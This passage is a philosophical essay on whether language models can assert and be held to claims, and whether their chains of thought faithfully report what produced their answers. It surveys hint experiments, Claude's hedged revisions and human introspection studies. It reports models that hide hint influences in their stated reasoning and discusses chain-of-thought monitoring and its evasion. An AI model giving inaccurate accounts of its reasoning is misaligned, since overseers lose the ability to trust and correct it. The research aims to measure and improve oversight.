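Another argument for excluding machines concerns what it is to follow a rule. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta, 2026) endorses the original article's claim that models conform to the patterns of good reasoning without being bound by its norms. Similarly, if a chessboard had grooves that kept the bishops on their diagonals, the bishops would never make an illegal move, but the grooves wouldn't be following the rules of chess. Brandom uses "regularism" for the mistake of equating following a rule with behaving regularly. He draws on Wittgenstein,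 whose remarks on rules also led Saul Kripke to argue that no past behaviour settles which rule someone was following.

The natural reply is that people do correct models, during training. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe the usual method. Human raters compare answers to a prompt x and prefer one, y_w, to another, y_l. Developers then train a second network, the reward model r, to make this quantity small:

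−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Arai and Tsugawa think this feedback is partly normative and that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models well. They also think we can apply the theory without deciding whether models have intentions, because Brandom explains meaning by public norms rather than private mental states.

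Sambrotta replies that feedback of this kind still teaches a model only which words tend to occur together. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having said something that she must now answer for. This is a real difference in how people treat the learner, but it doesn't show that children and models learn by fundamentally different processes. It also raises the question of whether people could start treating models as answerable too.

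For Brandom, a person's status depends heavily on how others treat her. Someone has the status of a good chess player only if the people she regards as good at chess recognise her as one. But recognition must be mutual, so she must also accept their authority to judge her. Even if we decided to hold the adviser to its word, it would still be unclear whether it had accepted anyone's authority or had only produced the text of someone who had.

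Marchettoni (2025) takes the more welcoming view in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. He argues that a neural network's complexity doesn't prevent a system from being a rational agent, and that any system able to join in Brandom's game has a place in the space of reasons. He seems right about complexity, since we accept a colleague's reasons without inspecting his neurons. Brandom has also written approvingly of Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. But the two sides disagree about what counts as playing the game. If making the right moves is enough, current models can already do much of it. Sambrotta would say that a system only simulates the moves unless it is bound by them.

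Must a player also be able to feel? Brandom distinguishes sentience, the conscious awareness that animals have, from sapience, the ability to understand and use concepts. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) among recent proposals that it doesn't, but argues that models lack both sentience and accountability. Accountability may itself depend on sentience. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can hold someone responsible only if punishment and remorse make sense for them, and punishment involves suffering. If they are right, a machine that can't suffer could conceivably understand everything it wrote and still be unable to answer for it.

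### Who makes the claim when a chatbot writes one?

To assert something is to put it forward as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accounts make norms essential to assertion, while others only describe what speakers do. The dispute over whether machines can assert has centred on norms, because a machine can clearly produce the right sentences.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for making an assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have tuned for correctness may meet it, but they think it still fails the second.

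Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, say that sanctioning on this account requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed its error-reporting button enough times. People are tracking its reliability and it responds, yet it seems absurd to say that they have punished it, because nothing is at stake for the thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it.

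The thermometer example is persuasive, but it is less clear that a speaker needs something to lose. A man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still lie. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being a bad reputation can hurt, even if he has stopped minding.

Another approach attributes the assertion to someone other than the machine. Philip Nickel illustrated this in 2013 with a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She does the talking, but the father is making the request and is responsible for it. A company might likewise speak through its chatbot. Courts have begun to reason in a similar way. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeal court in Hamm held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot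 was a third party, which is consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision about a company's chatbot.

Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, because no person chose or endorsed what it wrote. The proxy account works better where an organisation has endorsed a system's output in advance, as a police department might with automated traffic fines. Following Butlin and Viebahn, they also distinguish two kinds of proxy. One only reads out someone else's words, and a chatbot does more than that. The other interprets what the person she represents would say, but then she is making assertions of her own, so all the doubts about machine assertion apply again.

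Even if a hospital accepts liability for its adviser, the pharmacist may not get what she would from a colleague. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that commitments in speech hold between particular people, and questions whether naming an owner as the proxy fills the responsibility gap. The hospital's lawyers can settle a claim for damages next year, but they probably can't tell her this afternoon what supports the adviser's claim that two drugs interact.

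Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbots make literal assertions, so there are none to assign to anyone. He compares talking to a chatbot to a game of make-believe with a prop, as when children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. On his account, the chatbot's words are literally meaningless but mean something within the game, and we can learn about the world from them much as we do from scientific instruments. The pharmacist would then be pretending that an informed colleague is speaking and checking whether the pretence leads her to the truth.

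Mallory's make-believe account explains why people who doubt that chatbots mean anything can still converse with them. Williams and Bayne object that it leaves only a superficial difference between a chatbot and a calculator, though a calculator can't explain its answer, notice a contradiction or take something back. Sambrotta accepts much of Mallory's account and proposes calling chatbot statements "degenerate speech acts", which keep the form of an assertion without its commitments.

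Williams and Bayne argue that current chatbots are "proto-asserters", an intermediate status they also give to toddlers, who have a different mix of abilities. When you ask a toddler what she did today and she says "zoo!", it isn't clear that she has asserted anything. She may only partly understand the word, and she has little sense of her own credibility. But she is on the way to asserting things, just as a child taking a few hesitant steps is on the way to walking.

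Their evidence includes work by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two LLaMA-family models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that the models had something like beliefs that affected what they wrote, but it doesn't show that they had committed to defending those beliefs.

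Sambrotta rejects the comparison with toddlers, because a toddler partly grasps the norms that adults follow, whereas a model responds to a different, statistical kind of norm. Others doubt that anyone can half-assert something. But an intermediate status fits the uneven evidence better than a simple yes or no. A chatbot may be better than a toddler at defending what it says but, unlike a toddler, have nothing to lose. A proto-asserter would still give the pharmacist only part of what a colleague would, which is not enough for it to vouch for a drug dose.

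### Does relying on a model bring obligations?

People who rely on a model may take on commitments of their own, whatever the model has committed to. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) starts from a distinction between informants and mere sources of information. A thermometer is a mere source, and we ask only whether it is accurate. We challenge an informant, accept her corrections and get annoyed when she is evasive. Petruzella argues that most people treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation. When a chatbot replies that the user is right and it was mistaken, the user takes this as a correction, not just as a different output.

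He then argues that if we rely on a model's statements when we form beliefs and make decisions, we have already given those statements some standing and are obliged to assess them fairly. He says we can't engage with them as testimony on most subjects and then refuse to consider them on one subject without a good reason for the difference. His main example is models' statements about their own inner states, which people tend to dismiss because they come from a machine. He asks that we assess these statements by the procedures we use for other testimony, not that we believe them.

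The best objection, as Petruzella recognises, is that a model's statements about history have different backing from its statements about its own feelings. Its statements about history derive from the work of historians, but its training text describes human feelings, not its own. He replies that we trust models about history mainly because we can check the answers, and that there may be indirect ways to check statements about feelings too. That reply seems to concede much of the objection, since these indirect checks are much less developed than the ways we check history.

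The pharmacist's case is easier because the adviser is writing about kidneys, not about itself. If she follows its advice all morning, she can't reasonably dismiss an unwelcome warning in the afternoon just because a machine produced it. She would need a relevant reason, such as the adviser's poor record with that drug. This obligation falls on her, and it doesn't follow that the adviser has any obligation in return. She could also avoid the inconsistency by treating the adviser as an instrument all day. Sparrow and Flenady, who hold that machines assert nothing, likewise place the obligation on people, though their concern is what she owes to anyone who relies on her word.

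### Two challenges to one answer

Brandom's standard is demanding enough that a model might visibly fail it. Muhammad published a test of this in a student philosophy journal. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer opposed a ban and recommended regulation. Muhammad counted four commitments in it: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give real comfort, they also carry risks such as dependency, and regulation is therefore better than prohibition.

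In his first probe, Muhammad asked Claude to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious concerns and called for stronger regulation, but still opposed a ban. It compared AI companions with social media and dating apps, which governments regulate without banning. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is weaker if companies are manipulating lonely people, and Claude never revisited it.

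In the second probe, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged the tension with its earlier claim about comfort and wrote that a ban would become more defensible if the harms were severe and widespread, but it never wrote that the earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view without quite revising its own.

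The first probe is weak evidence for this conclusion. Loaded words add no facts, so a careful speaker might be right to keep her position when someone only redescribes the risks. The second probe is better evidence, because the stipulated finding counts against an earlier premise. But someone asked to suppose that a study exists can reasonably give a conditional answer, and short-term comfort is compatible with long-term harm. Muhammad replies that caution is fine in itself, but that by treating the evidence as hypothetical, Claude avoided ever having to give up its claim.

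One conversation can show very little. Muhammad didn't repeat the questions to see whether the answers varied, and he used one topic and one model, which newer models have since replaced. He also decided for himself which commitments the answer contained. He didn't compare Claude's answers with people's, and he concedes that many people would hedge in the same way. His defence is that a person belongs to a practice in which others can hold her to what she said last week, whereas it was the reader who connected Claude's three answers. That may well be true, but the probes didn't test it, since the whole exchange took place in one sitting. He does offer a method that others could apply to hundreds of answers.

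### Which parts of being bound could be tested?

Memory of past claims is the easiest part to examine. If the adviser says on Monday that two drugs interact, and another pharmacist asks about the same pair on Thursday, the adviser can take account of its earlier claim only if the software has stored it. A hospital could keep every claim with its stated grounds, show the adviser one that conflicts with its latest advice, and see whether it defends one of them or glosses over the conflict. Although the hospital would then be doing the remembering, doctors also rely on written notes, and what matters is that they accept the notes as a record of what they said. It is harder to decide who must answer for Monday's claim if the maker installs a new model on Wednesday.

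Withdrawal can also be tested, as long as the test covers more than the wording. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies because they lack the capacities that a sincere apology requires. A pharmacist can set sincerity aside and look at the effects. After correcting 182 to 82, she can check whether the second drug goes back to its normal dose and whether the wrong figure returns ten questions later. She should also dispute a figure that is correct, because an adviser that gives way to every objection isn't standing by its claims. Putting the same challenges to human pharmacists would show how much of any failure is peculiar to machines.

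Liability to sanction can be split into parts that match Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. A hospital can record how often the adviser is wrong, and the adviser's maker can measure whether error reports change its later behaviour. No similar measurement would show that losing credibility is bad for the adviser. The adviser might write that it minded, but a model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it had anything to lose.

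Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that tests of behaviour can't settle the matter. To be bound by a claim is to hold a position in a practice where others can challenge you and you bear the consequences, and in his view only the human side of a conversation with a model holds such a position now. He leaves open whether future institutions could change that. The objection is sound about behavioural tests, but there are other ways to find out who holds such a position. Passing the pharmacy examinations shows that a candidate could do the job, but she becomes a pharmacist only when a regulator registers her and can later strike her off. A test of memory or withdrawal likewise shows only what the adviser can do. To find out who holds the position, the hospital's pharmacist would have to look at its contract with the adviser's maker, which is unlikely to list the adviser as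 a party.

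## Are a model's stated reasons the ones that produced its answer?

A hospital could make someone answerable for every claim its adviser makes and still not know what produced the advice. In version C of the dosing case, the adviser cites the patient's weak kidneys, but its answer came from a doctor's remark that the dose "looks high". Experiments can show how often models state reasons that didn't produce their answers. Philosophers disagree about what a stated reason would have to match, since it isn't obvious that a machine has reasons at all.

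### Can a machine have reasons to report?

The dispute began with systems that score or classify things but can't give reasons for their outputs. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical personnel manager, Herbert, who thinks well of a job applicant called April. His company's software ranks her last. Herbert can't tell whether the ranking reflects something he missed or is a mistake, so either choice will be arbitrary.

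Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert needs the software's motivating reasons so that he can see whether he differs from the software on the facts, such as how much experience April has, or on what those facts favour. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software might count the bribe against April, while Herbert, who isn't very scrupulous, takes it as a sign of useful connections.

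Baum and colleagues propose a "functional picture" of motivating reasons that doesn't require awareness, in which a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. An explanation can leave most of them out, as people's explanations do, but the ones it names must have contributed to the output. If an image classifier labels a photo "wolf" because there is snow in it, the snow is its reason, and an explanation that mentions the snow exposes the fault.

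Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Most people would predict a chess computer's moves this way, by asking which move would best help it win. Similarly, we might treat a neural network that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending as believing that older prisoners with serious offences are high-risk. If that lets us predict its scores for new prisoners, Zerilli thinks the explanation is often enough for judging whether a score was justified, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to the belief. When a town council bans tall buildings, we ask for its main considerations, not brain scans of its members, and he sees no general reason to demand more from machines.

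Graff (2025) replies in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that neither of the two main families of views about reason explanations fits these systems. Causal and dispositional views hold that a person's reasons are among the states that cause or dispose her to act. But to have a motivating reason, she must also take the consideration to favour what she does, which is a normative attitude. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to such an attitude. Snow makes the classifier more likely to output "wolf", but a loose wire can also make a smoke detector more likely to sound, and we wouldn't say that the detector takes the wire as a reason to sound.

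On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. If a colleague tells you that a pharmacist lowered a dose because the patient's kidneys are weak, you can ask why that mattered to her, and he can tell you what she was worried about. Graff infers that anyone who gives a reason explanation must be able to answer such questions accurately, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. The network that scores prisoners has no recognisable concerns, and the tools that explain it can't supply any. Graff concludes that these tools give causal explanations, and that presenting their output as reasons may lead users to rely on it too much. Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who state a reason often go on to act in ways that fit it, and that users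 could wrongly expect the same of explanation software.

*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the opposite view, starting from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. The 2022 paper suggests how such an argument might go. A system that makes good recommendations across a wide range of cases is probably not just lucky, so it is probably responding to facts that favour those recommendations. An abstract for a 2026 workshop at Utrecht University adds that explanations in terms of a system's reasons can be faithful, not just convenient fictions. But good performance doesn't show which facts a system responds to. If doctors are usually right when they say a dose looks high, the adviser in version C could earn an excellent record by agreeing with them.

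Graff's argument was about black-box models and the separate tools that explain them, whereas a language model writes its own explanations. If the pharmacist asks why weak kidneys matter, the adviser can reply that the drug will build up and might harm the patient. So it can answer normative why-questions with concerns that anyone would recognise. This weakens the interpretative half of Graff's argument, but the answers must also be accurate. A fluent answer might express the concerns of the people whose writing the model learned from without describing anything that guided this recommendation.

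The causal half is harder to assess. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that weak kidneys favour a lower dose, and this step produces its recommendation. The model has then represented one thing as favouring another, and that representation has affected what it did. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) goes further and treats individual neurons as giving reasons for or against propositions. It reports that intervening on a network according to these reasons changes its behaviour as expected. Graff could reply that writing "this is a reason" isn't the same as taking it to be one. Graff's dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, also argues that AI systems lack moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities that give our words their point. No experiment on a model's explanations could settle that. But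 all sides can agree that a consideration wasn't the system's reason for an output if it made no difference to that output, and experiments can test whether it did.

### How researchers test faithfulness

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought does mention it. Planting a hint lets researchers know what very probably caused the answer, which they rarely know for an ordinary question.

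Other tests change the model's written steps but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that these alterations measure different things. Removing steps shows whether the model needs the text, while adding an error shows whether the text constrains what the model does next. If an added error doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or noticed the error and worked around it.

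*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a reasoning step is irrelevant if you can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. By this criterion, the statement about the kidneys in version C would be irrelevant.

A third kind of test uses the explanation to predict how the model will answer a changed prompt. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing whatever part of the prompt the chain of thought identified as decisive. If the chain of thought was faithful, the model's new answer should be the one it implies. This test also works for after-the-fact justifications, and users can run it without seeing a chain of thought.

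Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test more directly whether its stated reasons produced its answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that were active both when a model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed the shared concepts and measured Δp, the resulting fall in the probability of the answer. A large fall means the concepts helped produce the answer. The fall was greatest when they intervened in the middle to late layers of the network. They also found that overlap alone did not show that the shared concepts drove the answer. So even a close match between a model's text and its internal activity doesn't establish that the text is faithful.

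### What the experiments found

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they put the correct option in the same position, such as B, in every multiple-choice example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now very old models, often chose that position for the next question too. Barez and colleagues report that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

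Newer "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought, also often fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them on multiple-choice questions from the academic test sets MMLU and GPQA, using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a long and thorough explanation can still be unfaithful. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

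Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of these cases, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, to 89.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

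These results are much more encouraging than Anthropic's, but the two studies may not be comparable. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the earlier study. The studies may differ in what they count as acknowledging a hint. Researchers could disagree, for example, about a chain of thought that mentions that a professor favours option C but then argues for C on other grounds. In separate work, Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That could explain some of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

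How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged sycophancy hints, which invite them to agree with someone's opinion, in 53.9% of cases. We should treat this figure as rough, because Young's classification methods disagreed most about these hints. Agreement between two of the methods was only κ = 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

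Using a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. He takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter than chains of thought and leave most things out. Either way, the omission matters because most users never see the raw chain of thought.

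Hint experiments show only whether a model mentions a planted influence. A model could mention every hint and still leave out whatever affects its ordinary answers, such as a bias it learned in training. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything and, according to Young, also found it often.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue from such evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its answer. Besides hints, they cite cases in which a model made an error and silently corrected it. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value of 13 to calculate the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done something it didn't write down.

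They also cite research into how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found features that work like a table of approximate sums, such as "something near 36 plus something near 60", and others that calculate. But when they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation is an after-the-fact justification in the strict sense, because it correctly shows why the sum is 95 but doesn't describe how the model found it.

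Barez and colleagues worry that people will look for faults in the wrong place. A self-driving car's vision system might detect a cyclist but classify it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trusted the text would then investigate why the car hadn't seen anything. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 out of 42.

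Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly than this argument needs. They require the steps to be good reasoning as well as an accurate report. If an adviser lowered a dose because creatinine was a normal 82, and its chain of thought accurately reported this, the text would be unfaithful by their definition, yet the pharmacist could see from it exactly what to correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a later version of the paper, comes closer to what an overseer wants. It defines a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that gets the causes right.

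If a chain of thought isn't an explanation, what is it? Levy and colleagues, who compared models to a person with ten seconds of memory and a whiteboard, propose that it stores the state of an unfinished computation. They write this as

S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>)

Here S<sub>k</sub> is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the next piece to the end. At each step, the model reads S<sub>k</sub> and produces one more piece of text. The only other information that carries over is what the model could recompute from the text.

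On this view, the text is there to help the model with its next step and needn't record the previous one. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that works out two numbers of a series at a time but writes down only the second, so a reader couldn't tell that half of the results were missing. A model might even write "I need to reconsider this approach" without reconsidering anything.

Measured rates of faithfulness vary widely, so Levy and colleagues go too far in treating it as established that chains of thought are not faithful explanations. A scientist's laboratory notebook stores intermediate results for the scientist's own use, but a colleague can usually learn a lot from it, and Levy and colleagues accept that something similar might hold for models. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may tend to use words in roughly their ordinary senses, even when the words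 serve as working memory.

They also note that the text that best helps a model finish a calculation may be too compressed or repetitive to explain to a reader what happened. Developers who want text that does both may have to give up some performance, and training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning could make the text a worse guide to how it reached its answer.

### What unfaithful reasoning can still reveal

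The idea that text stores working state also gives overseers a reason to read it. If a task takes more steps than a model can complete in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, which an overseer can read. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, citing, among other studies, Emmons and colleagues' *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

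Unlike long calculations, hint experiments mostly involve questions that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. A model can use a hint that the answer is C without working anything out, so it has no need to mention the hint. Some chains of thought also contain text that doesn't help produce the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. We shouldn't assume that a chain of thought for a long calculation is as unreliable as one for a multiple-choice question with a hint.

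Suppose the adviser has to estimate kidney function from the patient's age, weight and creatinine, then adjust the dose for another medicine. It will probably write down the estimate and use it. But it doesn't need to calculate anything to agree with a doctor who thinks the dose looks high. So the chain of thought is likely to be most informative about the arithmetic and least informative about the doctor's influence in version C.

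Someone who reads many chains of thought can still detect an influence that they often omit. Suppose a doctor's remark changes the advice in ten cases, and each chain of thought independently has a 54% chance of mentioning it, in line with Young's rate for sycophancy hints. The chance that none mentions it is 0.46<sup>10</sup>, or less than one in 2,000. If the rate is 25%, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance is about 6%. According to Young, Baker and colleagues make a similar argument that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without exactly matching the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that overseers worry about.

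Sampling several chains of thought can expose an influence that some of them omit, but only if the omissions are fairly random. Some evidence suggests they aren't. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the chance of a mention is 2%, ten chains of thought will all omit the influence about 82% of the time. Models may also be relying less on written steps. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

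### What the pharmacist could find out in version C

The pharmacist in version C has only the adviser's recommendation and the words after "because". Young's results suggest the final answer might well leave out the doctor's remark, even if the chain of thought mentioned it. The remark also pointed towards the correct dose, so it is more like the helpful hints that DeepSeek-R1 almost never acknowledged. Checking the blood test won't reveal the omission, because the stated reason is true.

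She could learn more by changing the prompt and asking again. Varying both the doctor's remark and the blood test gives four combinations, shown here with the answers that two advisers would give.

| Doctor's remark | Kidney function | Adviser in version C | Adviser guided only by the kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Reduced | Lower dose | Lower dose |
| Absent | Reduced | Usual dose | Lower dose |
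| Present | Normal | Lower dose | Usual dose |
| Absent | Normal | Usual dose | Usual dose |

The original prompt is the first row, where the two advisers give the same answer and could write the same justification. The second and third rows distinguish them. Real models are less consistent, so someone would need to run each combination several times, which is a job for the hospital's testing team rather than a busy pharmacist. The team might also find an adviser that lowers the dose in each of the first three rows. Either weak kidneys or a doctor's remark would be enough for that adviser to lower the dose, so "because kidney function is reduced" would be true but incomplete.

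Baum and colleagues could say that the adviser's motivating reason in version C was the doctor's remark. Zerilli would have to reject the explanation about the kidneys, because it predicts wrongly in two of the four rows. Graff would call the remark a cause and deny that the adviser had a reason. But none of them could accept the adviser's explanation of its advice, even though everything it wrote about the patient was true.

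## Are human reasons any better verified?

A human colleague could mislead the pharmacist in the same way as the adviser in version C. Suppose he lowers a dose because a doctor remarked that it looked high, then sincerely tells the pharmacist that he did it because the patient's kidneys are weak. She would probably accept his explanation without testing it, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

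Zerilli and colleagues make this complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We can set out the parity argument like this:

1. People often cannot report what moved them to a decision.
2. We accept the reasons they state anyway.
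3. Machine justifications don't differ from human ones in any way that should affect whether we accept them.
4. So we should accept machine justifications on the same terms.

Supporters of the argument usually focus on the evidence about people. But without premise 3, people's poor record would not be a reason to accept a machine's poor record.

### What people miss about their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

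Nisbett and Wilson also described an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead.

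These studies work like the hint experiments on language models and have a similar limitation. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, studied how people explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those they reported afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

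Raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real ones. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, so people sometimes still gave their original reason. The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but it doesn't show that their explanations of real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility because the two kinds of explanation look so similar.

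Choice blindness also affects political opinions. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to put them in the opposite political camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried this in Argentina, in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. People were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, so they may have sensed something was wrong.

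Later work suggests that premise 1 applies less widely. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another (1 would be a perfect match). Decision scientists had predicted 0.44. For choices between films, the correlation was 0.57.

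To test whether people had inferred their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that those people had some knowledge an outsider lacked.

These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose and asked only about features that were openly presented. People may know quite well how they weighed the considerations in front of them and still miss an influence they never regarded as a consideration. The pharmacist's colleague might correctly report that he gave more weight to the kidneys than to the infection, without realising that the doctor's remark had swayed him.

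*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking study doesn't count against introspection at all. On this view, critics have confused the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with the causes of that process. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a pharmacist who needs to know what caused the dose to change.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

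Mercier and Sperber pointed out in 2011 that researchers had thoroughly studied how people reason but had seldom asked why they do it. They proposed that reasoning evolved for argument. On their account, people produce reasons to persuade others and evaluate other people's reasons to avoid being misled. This could explain why people explain themselves so readily even if they are often wrong about what moved them.

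On this theory, it makes sense to be lazy when producing arguments. A weak argument may be enough, and if it isn't, the listener's objections show the speaker what to improve. But people should be stricter with the arguments of others, who may be trying to persuade them of something false.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by showing people their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another person. For one problem, the argument was their own, and the researchers told them they had originally given a different answer.

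About half of the participants later said they had noticed the trick. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of their arguments for right ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, produced similar results. Its participants also gave a quick answer before explaining it, and they rarely changed that answer when they had to justify it, whether it was right or wrong.

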